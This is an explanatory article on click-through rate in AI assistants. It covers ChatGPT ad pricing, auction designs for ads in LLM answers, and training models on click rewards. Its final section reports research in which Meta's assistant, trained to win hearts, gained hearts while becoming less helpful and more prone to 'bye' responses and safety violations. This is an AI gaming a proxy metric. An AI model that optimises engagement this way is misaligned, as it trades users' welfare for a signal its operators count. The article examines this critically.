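# Click-through rate in commercial AI assistants: its use as a target and a warning sign, and its link to user welfare

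## What a click-through rate is and where assistants collect clicks

Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by its impressions, the number of times it was shown to a user. Advertisers have used it to judge web advertisements since the mid-1990s. It now also matters for AI assistants, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation and that many people use for free. The companies behind them earn money when users click on ads, and they can also use clicks to choose which questions to suggest next and to train their models. Clicks are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether the people who clicked were glad they did or were better off for it. Most disputes about click rates in assistants arise from that difficulty.

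Suppose an ad for hiking boots appears 10,000 times below an assistant's answers and users click on it 50 times. The CTR is 50 divided by 10,000, or 0.5%. If the advertiser pays by cost per click (CPC), at $3 a click, the bill is $150. If the advertiser pays by cost per thousand impressions (CPM, from the Latin *mille*), at $60 per thousand, the bill is $600 however many users click. Suppose two of the 50 visitors then buy boots. Each purchase is a conversion, which means an action the advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Each sale has cost the advertiser $75 under CPC or $300 under CPM.

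The boots are invented, but the prices are realistic. The trade outlet PPC Land reports an estimated CTR of 0.50% for ChatGPT ads in mid-2026, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The $60 CPM is what ChatGPT's ads cost when they began.

Under click pricing, the company that runs the assistant earns 1,000 × CTR × CPC per thousand impressions, which is $15 in the example. To earn the $60 it would get from selling impressions, it would need a CTR of 2% at the same price per click. Doubling the CTR doubles the income without adding any ads. The company has to choose an ad before it knows whether anyone will click, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that this user will click on the ad in this context. This estimate, called the predicted CTR, feeds into the auction that picks the ad.

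### What each party wants from a click

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) points out that search advertising has no unit of sale that suits everyone involved. The advertiser wants customers and would ideally pay per purchase, while the search company wants revenue from every search and would ideally charge each time it shows an ad. Paying per click is a compromise in which the search company earns nothing if nobody clicks, and the advertiser pays for clicks even if they don't lead to purchases. A company that sells ads in an assistant is in the same position as the search company.

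The user has no part in this bargain. Someone who asks about boots may want to buy a pair, compare a few, or only find out whether leather needs waxing. A click takes some of that person's time and attention, and perhaps money later. All three parties benefit when the ad leads to something the user was looking for. OpenAI appealed to that case when it introduced click pricing, writing in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that a click "can be a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant".

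The summary of MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes ads that drew clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into a problem after the click. When advertisers pay per click, OpenAI earns the same amount whether or not the visit leads to a sale. OpenAI partly addresses this with a type of campaign that looks for users who are likely to convert, although under click billing it still charges for the click. These campaigns bring OpenAI's interest closer to the advertiser's, but they do less for the user, since a purchase that the buyer regrets still counts as a conversion.

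### Where an assistant collects clicks

A traditional search results page is a list of links, some of them sponsored, and clicking one is the main way to get an answer. This is less true than it was, because Google shows machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on 43% of US searches, according to figures in PPC Land. An assistant answers in the conversation itself, so clicks are mostly optional, and a user who clicks on nothing may have got everything they came for.

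Labelled ads are the most familiar place where assistants collect clicks. In ChatGPT, an ad appears below the response with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text, an image and a link to the advertiser's page. OpenAI's system matches ads to the current conversation and, if ad personalisation is on, to some signals from the user's wider history with ChatGPT. People using a search page were probably going to click a link anyway, but people who have just read a finished answer don't need to click the ad below it.

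The early numbers fit that difference, though they don't prove it. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* reported that one advertiser had a CTR of 0.91% in the first weeks of ChatGPT's ads, against a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search in the same sector. The figure comes from a single client of one analytics firm. Position may also explain part of the gap. Edelman and colleagues note that users click more on ads at the top of a results page than on those at the bottom, and ChatGPT's ads come after the answer.

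OpenAI has been trying formats that change what a click does. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad with a "Learn more" button that appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a click on an ad opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The click leads from one chat to another, whereas a click on a search ad takes the user to a website that plainly belongs to someone else.

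Product links are clickable items within or beside the answer, such as a card with a picture, a price and a shop's name. Users of a search page choose among links based on a title and a short extract, whereas an assistant often gives several sentences about why a product fits before showing it. A click may therefore reflect the assistant's recommendation as much as the user's own comparison. Assistants also link to sources. Microsoft's *Driving more traffic and value to publishers from the new Bing* describes links inside the chat answers and "learn more" links below them, and says that Microsoft judged its success partly by the traffic it sent to publishers. A click on a source is hard to interpret, because the reader may be interested in the subject or may doubt the answer and want to check it.

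Suggested follow-up questions, by contrast, keep the user inside the assistant, which treats the clicked question as the next message. No advertiser pays for that click, but it lengthens the conversation, which has commercial value. In the data that PPC Land reports, 66.3% of ChatGPT's ads appeared after the second prompt or later. The closest equivalent on a search page is the list of related searches, which is most useful to someone whose first search went badly, whereas an assistant can offer another question even when its first answer was complete.

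Notifications have no real counterpart on a search results page. A search engine shows results only after a user enters a query, whereas a notification reaches people who are doing something else and prompts them to return. Each delivered message is an impression, and opening it is a click. The resulting CTR closely resembles other engagement metrics, which measure what users do with a product (clicks, reactions, time spent, return visits) rather than what they say about it or gain from it.

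### From banner ads to ads in ChatGPT

The first banner ads went live on October 27, 1994, on HotWired, an early offshoot of *Wired* magazine. Guinness World Records' *First banner ad* counts 14 that day and lists AT&T's as probably the first. The founder of the agency that made the AT&T ad recalled a click-through rate of 44% in an interview with Digiday, and CBS News reported another participant's figure of 78% for his own campaign. Both figures are recollections from a time when staff counted impressions by hand from server logs, so they are better evidence that the ads were a novelty than of any exact rate. The average click-through rate for banners has since fallen to about 0.1%.

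Websites sold those early ads by the impression, usually in blocks of a thousand. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, let advertisers bid on search terms and charged them for each click. Google launched its own pay-per-click system, AdWords Select, in February 2002. It ranked ads by multiplying each bid by a "quality score", which, according to Edelman and colleagues, was at first the ad's estimated CTR. A prediction about clicks therefore helped decide which ads a person saw. More than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 came from auctions of this kind.

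Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and, for the time being, carried its existing search ads over into the chat with little change. That same week, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi told Fortune (2023) that the company was not yet sure what the ideal ads would look like. Marketing Dive also noted that Bing Chat had contained ads in some form since its debut. By May, Microsoft's *A new solution to monetize AI-powered chat experiences* (2023) reported more than half a billion chats and described Bing as the first major free consumer service to combine advertising with large language models in chat. It also offered other companies a tool for placing ads in their own chatbots.

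OpenAI came later and grew much faster. It confirmed its advertising plans on January 16, 2026, and began a pilot on February 9 for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. PPC Land reports that advertisers paid $60 per thousand impressions and had to commit at least $200,000, which kept out nearly everyone except large brands. Within six weeks, annualised revenue had passed $100 million and there were more than 600 advertisers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. On May 5 OpenAI added click pricing and began to open a self-service tool to smaller businesses. ChatGPT had gone from selling impressions to selling clicks in less than three months, a step that took the web about three years.

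In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the expansion of ads to 31 European markets. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion and reported that most campaigns now used bidding by click or by outcome. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by October 21 ads had reached 89 countries and drawn over 100,000 advertisers since launch, and that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI does not show ads to Plus and Pro subscribers or to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

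The share of conversations that contain an ad is a better guide to what people encounter. Similarweb, an analytics firm, put it at 14% of US desktop chats in May 2026 and 26% in June. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports from the same research that 65% of users keep chatting after an ad appears. Click-through rates also vary by country. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*, reported rates above 1% in four markets, but not in the United States. All of these figures are estimates from Similarweb's panel, and the firm sells advertising measurement, so the direction of change is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

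### Clicks as a target and clicks as a warning

People almost always use a CTR as a proxy for the quantity that matters to them. An advertiser who cares about sales watches clicks because they come sooner and in larger numbers than sales. A product team that wants helpful follow-up questions may count clicks on them because it has no direct measure of how helpful they are.

A company makes the CTR a target when it trains, ranks or manages a system to increase it. For example, an advertiser who chooses "Clicks" in OpenAI's ad tool is asking the system to optimise for traffic. That target governs which ads appear. OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, so a click target for ads need not be a target for the assistant's own writing.

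Companies commonly use A/B tests to pursue a target. To compare two wordings of its suggested questions, for example, a company randomly divides users into two groups, shows each group one wording and keeps everything else the same. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in CTR too large to be luck must come from the wording, and the company adopts the wording with the higher CTR. This method reliably establishes cause and effect, but only for the quantity the company chose to compare. If the company doesn't measure how well informed users are, it can reject a wording that left them better informed.

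Engineers can use a reward model to make click-through rate a training target. They build the reward model from records of which outputs users clicked on and which they ignored, and it gives any new output a score. They then train a second model, perhaps the one that writes the suggested questions, to produce outputs with higher scores. This training changes what the system writes, whereas an A/B test only picks between versions that somebody has already written.

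A risk metric is a quantity that a company watches for signs of harm and does not try to raise. Suppose the CTR on loan ads doubles within two weeks among people who have been asking about overdue rent. A team with a CTR target would count the increase as a success, while a team that treats CTR as a risk metric would have reason to read some of the ads and find out what they promised. A higher value is better for a target, up to whatever limit the company sets. For a risk metric, the team looks for departures from the normal range, and a sudden fall may deserve as much attention as a rise.

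OpenAI does some monitoring of this kind. In its August announcement, it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" during the rollout, and that this gave it confidence to expand. It did not publish the measures or say how far they would have to drop before it slowed down.

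## How predicted clicks set the price and choice of ads

When advertisers pay by the click, the most a company can expect to earn from showing an ad once is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted CTR, so a high bid alone is a poor reason to show an ad. *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a Google Research paper, therefore treats click prediction as a requirement for any scheme that charges by the click.

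### How search auctions rank and price ads

Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, write the search company's problem as a sum. Let bᵢ be advertiser i's bid per click, αᵢⱼ the predicted CTR of ad i in slot j, and xᵢⱼ a number that is 1 if ad i goes into slot j and 0 otherwise. The company chooses the arrangement that makes

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ bᵢ xᵢⱼ

as large as possible, with no ad in two slots and no slot holding two ads. If there is room for only one ad, the sum reduces to a simple rule: show the ad with the highest bid times predicted CTR.

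Suppose two bootmakers compete for the space below one answer. The last column of the table comes into play further on.

| | Bid per click | Predicted CTR | Bid × predicted CTR | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $5 | 0.6% | $0.030 | 0.95 |
| Ad B | $3 | 1.2% | $0.036 | 0.80 |

B wins, despite its lower bid. Under a second-price rule, it pays the price per click at which it would have tied with A, which is $0.030 divided by 0.012, or $2.50. The company can then expect $30 per thousand impressions. If it had ranked the ads by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $3 per click, and at A's CTR of 0.6% the company would have expected only $18 per thousand.

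When there is only one slot to sell, this rule gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. B's bid decides whether B wins but doesn't change the $2.50 it pays. If a click is worth $3 to B, bidding $4 could only win it extra auctions in which it pays more than $3, and bidding $2 would lose it this auction, which it could have won at a profit. Edelman and colleagues showed that with several slots, honest bidding is not generally the best strategy in the kind of auction that search companies use, since an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding low and taking a cheaper slot. Economists often turn instead to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which makes honest bidding the best strategy again by charging each winner for the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders.

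The predicted CTR affects the price as well as the ranking. If B rewrites its ad and the prediction rises to 1.5%, its price per click falls to $2. Advertisers therefore get a discount for ads that people are more likely to click, whether the reason might be a clear description of the boots or a vague promise of 70% off.

Prediction errors cost the company money. If users really click on B only 0.8% of the time, the company earns $20 per thousand impressions at $2.50 a click. With the correct figure, it would have shown A at $4 a click and earned $24.

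### Putting a price on satisfaction

Nothing in this calculation measures whether the user was happy with the result. A company could predict that too, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add it to the score:

score = bid × predicted CTR + λ × predicted satisfaction

Here λ is the dollar value, per impression, that the company puts on a full point of satisfaction. In the example, B is ahead by $0.006 in expected value and A is ahead by 0.15 in satisfaction, so A wins when λ is above $0.006 ÷ 0.15, or $0.04.

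This choice lowers the company's expected income because a satisfying ad now gets a discount, as a clickable one did before. At a λ of $0.05, A wins and pays $4.75 a click, just enough to tie with B, and the company's expected income falls from $30 to $28.50 per thousand impressions. At a λ of $0.10, A pays $3.50 a click and the income falls to $21.

The company can also use the same score to decide when to show no ad. Suppose predicted satisfaction would be 0.98 with no ad. Showing no ad would then score higher than B once λ passed $0.20, and higher than A once λ passed $1.

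The weighted sum is only the simplest option, and Feizi and colleagues do not specify the form of the score. They describe the company's goal as long-term revenue, which means balancing current earnings against keeping users. On that reasoning, λ is a forecast of the money the company loses when disappointed users leave. Disappointed users who stay, perhaps because the alternatives are no better, would have little effect on λ.

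### Auctions for ads inside the answer

OpenAI places its ads below ChatGPT's answers, but much of the research concerns ads within the answer itself. In an example from Feizi and colleagues, a user asks how a computer's processor and memory interact. The assistant explains, and then adds that "Laptop L" from "Brand B" is optimised for exactly this. Their proposed system produces such an answer in four modules:

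1. The modification module rewrites the original answer once for each competing ad. Either the company or the advertisers can do the rewriting.
2. The bidding module collects a bid for each rewritten answer. The advertiser may have committed to bids on certain keywords in advance, or it may see the question and the rewritten answer before it names a price.
3. The prediction module estimates two numbers for each rewritten answer: a satisfaction rate and a CTR.
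4. The auction module combines the bid with both predictions, picks the winner and sets the payment.

The two predictions are separate because the laptop sentence could attract clicks and still annoy most readers. An advertiser that sees the rewritten answer can also bid less if the writing is clumsy, since a poor experience may put people off the product. However, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* that bidding on individual queries threatens privacy because it can show advertisers what users have asked.

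Clicks are harder to predict in an assistant's answer than on a search page. A search ad looks the same each time, so the company can learn from thousands of impressions. It needs that many to tell ads apart. In 1,000 impressions each, ads with true CTRs of 0.6% and 1.2% would get about 6 and 12 clicks, and two ads with the same true CTR would differ by that much through luck about one time in five. With 10,000 impressions each, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the same gap in CTR. A sentence written for a single conversation gets one impression, so the company has to judge it from how similar passages did in similar conversations. Satisfaction is also harder to predict. On a search page it depends mostly on how many ads there are and where they appear, but in an answer it also depends on how the assistant works the ad into the text.

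Dubey and colleagues deal with a related problem, which is how an auction can set prices before the text exists. In their design, a language model writes a paragraph summarising several ads. The auction gives each ad a share of "prominence", and the model writes the paragraph to match, for instance by giving a more prominent ad more words. The company only has to predict an ad's average CTR at a given prominence, across all the paragraphs the model might write. This works if higher bids bring more prominence, if the predictions are right on average, and if readers give each ad attention in proportion to its prominence. The paper defines the last condition only informally, because there is no mathematical definition of a reader's attention, and suggests checking it with panels of users. Its experiments used synthetic queries and ads. The design may become more relevant to ChatGPT, since MarTech's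 *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a small test in which several advertisers share one placement.

In the design by Xu and colleagues, the assistant first writes an answer without ads, and an auction then inserts finished, labelled ads between its sentences. Advertisers bid in advance on broad "genres" such as hotels or airlines, and the company estimates how well each genre fits each gap in the answer. Suppose an airline values an impression at $0.05 next to text about flights and $0.01 next to text about hotels. If the company estimates an 80% chance that a passage is about flights and a 20% chance that it is about hotels, the airline's value for that gap is $0.042. The formula doesn't use predicted CTR, because advertisers work out what an impression is worth and the company predicts only the fit. In the paper's tests, the best language models' estimates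 of fit had a correlation of about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people.

Ads in the same answer also compete for clicks. If readers go from top to bottom and stop at their first click, an early ad takes clicks from every ad below it. A higher bid may then change the arrangement so that the advertiser ends up behind a strong competitor and gets fewer clicks, which weakens the incentive to bid honestly. *Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with "click thinning", which omits ads at random, earlier ones more often.

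To see how it works, take two ads that each have a 50% chance of a click from a reader who reaches them. The company shows the first ad half the time, so its overall chance of a click is 25%. The other 75% of readers get as far as the second ad's position. The company shows the second ad two-thirds of the time, and half of those who see it click, which again gives 25%. In general, if pₑ is an ad's chance of a click from a reader who reaches it, thinning makes its overall chance

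pₑ ÷ (1 + the sum of p over all selected ads)

wherever it appears in the answer. Because order no longer matters, a higher bid can never reduce an advertiser's chance of a click, and VCG-style payments make honest bidding the best strategy on average.

Leaving out ads reduces total click value, but Liu and colleagues prove that the mechanism always achieves at least half of the maximum. The loss is much smaller when clicks are rare. With at most two ads and CTRs of no more than 1%, a refined version guarantees about 99% of the maximum. Click thinning assumes that the company already knows the CTRs, so the company must still predict them. However, randomly omitting ads lets the company check whether an ad's CTR stays the same when other ads are missing.

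### Who counts in "social welfare"

Papers on auctions usually evaluate a design by its social welfare, meaning the total value it creates for the parties it counts. When an advertiser pays $2.50 for a click worth $3 to it, the advertiser gains $0.50 and the company gains $2.50. Their combined gain is $3, the click's value to the advertiser, because the payment only moves money between them. If advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, the search formula adds up these values, each weighted by the chance of a click.

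This total doesn't include the user's utility. Feizi and colleagues point this out for search advertising and suggest that an assistant's auction may need to include it, based on predicted satisfaction. Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of advertiser and platform utilities. In their exploratory survey of 48 people, 64.6% rated ads in assistants' responses unacceptable and 4.2% rated them acceptable. Those concerns influenced the design, which requires visible labels and lets the company screen ads beforehand, but they aren't part of the quantity that the auction maximises. Liu and colleagues use "welfare" for advertisers' total click value and treat answer quality and user welfare as separate objectives. Dubey and colleagues are a partial exception because they allow for an objective that includes content quality alongside the bids.

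There is a reasonable defence of leaving users out of the welfare total. Ranking by bid times CTR gives them some influence, because an ad that interests nobody will lose even with a large bid. If people click mainly on what is useful to them, the total also follows their interests fairly well, but the auction theory doesn't test that assumption. A proof that a design achieves at least half of the possible welfare concerns only value to advertisers, not how well users' lives go, which is the more usual meaning of "welfare".

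### What OpenAI discloses about its auction

One version of OpenAI's help page for advertisers describes "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction" meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users. A later version omits that description and includes more about automatic bidding, but the change in wording doesn't show that the auction changed.

OpenAI has not explained what "relevance" means in ChatGPT's ad auction. It might mean predicted CTR, as Google's quality score did at first, in which case the auction would follow the rule in the boots example. It might also mean how closely an ad matches the subject of the conversation, or a mixture of the two. The best clue is OpenAI's guide for developers, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, which lists ad quality, relevance, click likelihood and conversion likelihood as separate inputs. At least in those campaigns, relevance seems to be something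 other than predicted CTR. The guide gives no weights and doesn't cover ordinary click campaigns.

OpenAI probably needs to predict clicks for those as well. A bid of $60 per thousand impressions is worth $0.06 per impression, and a bid of $5 per click matches that only at a CTR of 1.2%. OpenAI does not say whether the two kinds of bid compete for the same space, but if they do, it has to estimate the CTR to compare them.

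Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Outcome campaigns add another prediction, the likelihood of a conversion. The advertiser sets the most it would bid for a conversion, and the system uses the prediction to work out the bid in the auction, according to OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*. If the limit is $100 and the system predicts that 3% of clicks will lead to a sale, the natural bid is $3 a click. Under click billing, the advertiser pays for the clicks even if the prediction is wrong, so if only 1% of them lead to a sale, each sale could cost as much as $300.

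OpenAI also sets many of the bids. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes automatic bidding to get as many clicks or conversions as possible within a budget, and eligible new ad groups use it by default. The usual argument for second-price auctions assumes that advertisers choose their own bids. Here OpenAI estimates the chance of a click, sets the bid and runs the auction, so advertisers have to trust it at each stage.

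Advertisers have little to check the results against. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* (Osmundson, 2026) reported costs per click from $3 to $22. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers states that the company has no performance benchmarks yet, and Search Engine Journal notes that there is little auction-level reporting to explain why one advertiser pays much more than another. Under the search formula, a high price can result from strong competition or from a low predicted CTR. An advertiser whose ad has a predicted CTR of 0.15% would have to bid $20 a click to match ad A. If it can't see the prediction, it doesn't know whether to rewrite the ad or look for a subject with less competition.

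### Why companies prefer clicks to purchases

OpenAI updates advertisers' click figures about every 15 minutes, whereas a purchase may come days later or not at all. Clicks also give a steadier signal than sales because there are more of them. The previous section's example had 50 clicks but only two sales. By chance alone, a count typically varies by about its square root, which is 7 for the 50 clicks (14%) but 1.4 for the two sales (71%). An advertiser that switched to a new ad because sales had gone from two to three would be reacting to noise. OpenAI similarly warns that performance is harder to evaluate when events happen too rarely.

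The company also records clicks itself, but it needs the advertiser's website to report a sale. Even click counts can be disputed. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, the founder of a marketing firm reported that ChatGPT's count never quite matched the one in Google Analytics, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. OpenAI's automated ad reviewers, which visit advertisers' pages, may explain part of the difference. OpenAI doesn't charge for those visits, but outside analytics tools may classify them as paid traffic.

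### How well clicks measure value to advertisers

By click rate alone, ChatGPT's ads seem to do fairly well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026) reports an overall CTR of 0.68% in May, with 1% for the top quartile, 1.57% for the best brands and a peak of 5.4%. Similarweb put ordinary display advertising at around 0.35%. These are averages for ads that had already won an auction, so they don't show how often people would click on a typical ad from the whole pool.

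Southern's report of CTRs above 1% in four markets but not in the United States is harder to interpret. American users have had ads the longest, so part of the gap could be because ads are newer elsewhere. The mix of advertisers also differs between countries, and small samples add noise. If a panel recorded 5,000 ads in one market and 50 clicks on them, the measured CTR would be 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

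SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, wanted its ads to win customers, not just clicks. MediaPost reports that the ads had more than 97,000 impressions and 1,263 clicks over two weeks in four countries. The CTR was 1.30%, well above the overall averages, but very few people signed up and the firm decided not to continue. The firm believes this is because its best customers are heavy users of AI, who tend to pay for ad-free plans. If so, the predicted CTRs may have been accurate even though the clicks came from people who were unlikely to become customers. The platform also had no conversion data at the time that it could use to direct the ads to likely customers.

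The same firm's study of 50,006 commercial prompts found that 14.35% of ChatGPT's ads were unrelated to the prompt's topic. The share was above half in some niches, including relationships, and news and politics. People might still click on some of these ads, so a high CTR would not show that the ads had been matched well to the prompts.

*ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports broader evidence on sales, from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that used Google Analytics data from almost 1,900 online shops. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 of revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to be as good a buy as a Google click. The largest account whose prices are publicly known paid $1.72. At the average revenue per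 visit, that advertiser would get back about 52 cents in sales for each dollar it spent on ads, before paying for the goods. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) adds that most of the advertisers had no sales at all from these visits, so the average revenue comes entirely from a minority of shops.

A click in ChatGPT is therefore worth much less to a shop than a click in Google search. One likely reason is that people often use ChatGPT while they are still comparing options. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a journal article, also found modest revenue per session from unpaid links, which suggests that the low value is not limited to ads.

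OpenAI argues that clicks miss part of an ad's value because someone may see the ad and buy later without clicking. It now offers conversion campaigns that charge by the impression and count some purchases made after a user has seen an ad but not clicked it. It tells advertisers that "Selecting Clicks will lower your conversions". That may be true, but some of those buyers would have bought anyway, and only a comparison with similar people who did not see the ad would show how many. Charging by the impression also moves the risk of an ignored ad from OpenAI to the advertiser.

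Kaiser and Schulze compared countries where OpenAI had introduced ads with the European Union, which had none until August 24, 2026, two days after their data ended. According to Rijo, the arrival of ads coincided with a fall of 6 to 8% in unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops. If some of those people clicked on ads instead, shops were paying for visitors they would otherwise have had for free. But people may also have been using ChatGPT less for shopping, and the fall alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

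Both sets of figures have limits. Similarweb estimates CTRs from a panel of users, and Kaiser and Schulze's data come from shops that a market-intelligence company tracks. Shops are only part of the market. The biggest advertiser in SE Ranking's study was BestMoney, a financial platform that accounted for 13.56% of all ads. A bank or an insurer may earn far more than $0.89 from the average click. OpenAI cites a retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending over 28 days, but a company choosing its own examples will naturally pick good ones.

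By the working paper's estimates, OpenAI earns about $1 a year from ads per free user and spends about $5 on computing to answer that user's questions. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply ad revenue of about $40 per free user. Shops are unlikely to pay much more for clicks that already cost them more than they return, so the increase would have to come from more ads, more clicks on each ad, or clicks that lead to more sales. Rijo describes ads inside the answers as the obvious fix, but warns that they could make people trust ChatGPT less.

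## What happens when a model is trained to win clicks

An ad auction uses predicted CTR to pick a winner from existing texts. Engineers can also use the prediction as a reward to train the model that writes the texts. Meta has done this for ad copy, and Baidu and ByteDance for the follow-up questions their assistants suggest. Clicks rose in all three cases, but some versions also produced more repetition and excess length, which the engineers had to find ways to remove.

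### From a click log to a reward

Training a model to win clicks starts with a log of impressions, which records what each user saw, the context in which it appeared and whether the user clicked. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang et al., 2025) uses 14 days of such logs from Baidu's assistant. Meta had cleaner data because advertisers on Facebook often try several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. A difference in CTR between two of those texts therefore mostly reflects either the wording or chance. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) uses about 7 million pairs of texts from such ads, all with at least 2,000 impressions per text.

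Next, the engineers correct for position. As with search ads, a place at the top brings extra clicks, so a model trained on uncorrected logs would learn to imitate whatever the old system had put there. Baidu gives its click predictor the position of each question as an input, so the predictor can attribute part of a click to placement. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method for ByteDance's assistant Cici, which keeps only the cases in which a user clicked the second or third suggestion and treats a suggestion above it as the rejected option. The user probably did prefer the clicked suggestion, having chosen it despite its worse position. However, a first-place suggestion can then enter the data only as a rejected option, which may overcorrect for position.

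The engineers then fit a reward model to these records. Baidu's version estimates the probability of a click on each question. Meta's gives every text a score r, and the estimated chance that text 1 has a higher CTR than text 2 is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of getting the higher CTR, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. Even the pairwise model picked the better of two unseen texts only about 57% of the time. That is still enough to train on, because a small advantage over chance adds up across very many comparisons.

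In the last two steps, the language model writes candidate texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this procedure would favour any text with a high score, however odd. The engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For AdLlama, Meta's model for ad text, the training maximised the average of

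r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the rewritten text, and r is the reward model's score. The current model is π and the starting model is π_ref. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is zero if nothing has changed. If training had made a certain text 20 times as likely, the logarithm would be about 3, and with β at 0.1 that text would lose 0.3 points of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old wording. The length term, weighted by α, counters the model's tendency to write ads that are too long.

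Baidu used a shorter procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each conversation, the model generated several lists of questions. The engineers chose one list with a high total predicted CTR and one with a low total, then trained the model to prefer the first. The DPO formula compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, which limits drift in much the same way as Meta's penalty.

### AdLlama's test on Facebook

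AdLlama suggests rewordings of ads that advertisers have written. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five texts per ad. For 10 weeks from February 16, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate a set of curated ads. AdLlama produced a 6.7% higher CTR than the other model did, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

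The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%. The test also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how either would do against the advertiser's own text.

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they created no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also have raised the CTR a little, even if the average text was no better, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best and had more to choose from in the AdLlama group.

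The test measured clicks, impressions, ads and variations, but not whether the people who clicked bought anything, found what the ad had promised or were glad they had clicked. The paper also reports no check of whether AdLlama's texts were as accurate as the imitation model's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CTR is a proxy for the conversion rate, which they considered too noisy to use as a reward, but they still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That holds only if the new clicks are worth about as much as the old ones, because a 6% fall in the share of clickers who bought something would leave sales unchanged.

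### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Hearts, a signal closely related to clicks, show how this happens. Users of Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold on a response to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and checked it on ten versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had directly trained to win hearts. The heart looked like an excellent measure, since the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of real hearts, and predicted hearts were also positively correlated with helpfulness.

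Han and colleagues then made predicted hearts a training target. They trained three versions of the assistant, rewarding each for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3) and changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
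|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 (moderate) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 (aggressive) | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose and helpfulness fell, although the two had previously been positively correlated. The trade-off looks poor in absolute terms. Only about one response in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model based on expert annotators' preferences and is averaged over a fixed set of prompts, so the loss is not confined to the few conversations in which somebody gives a heart.

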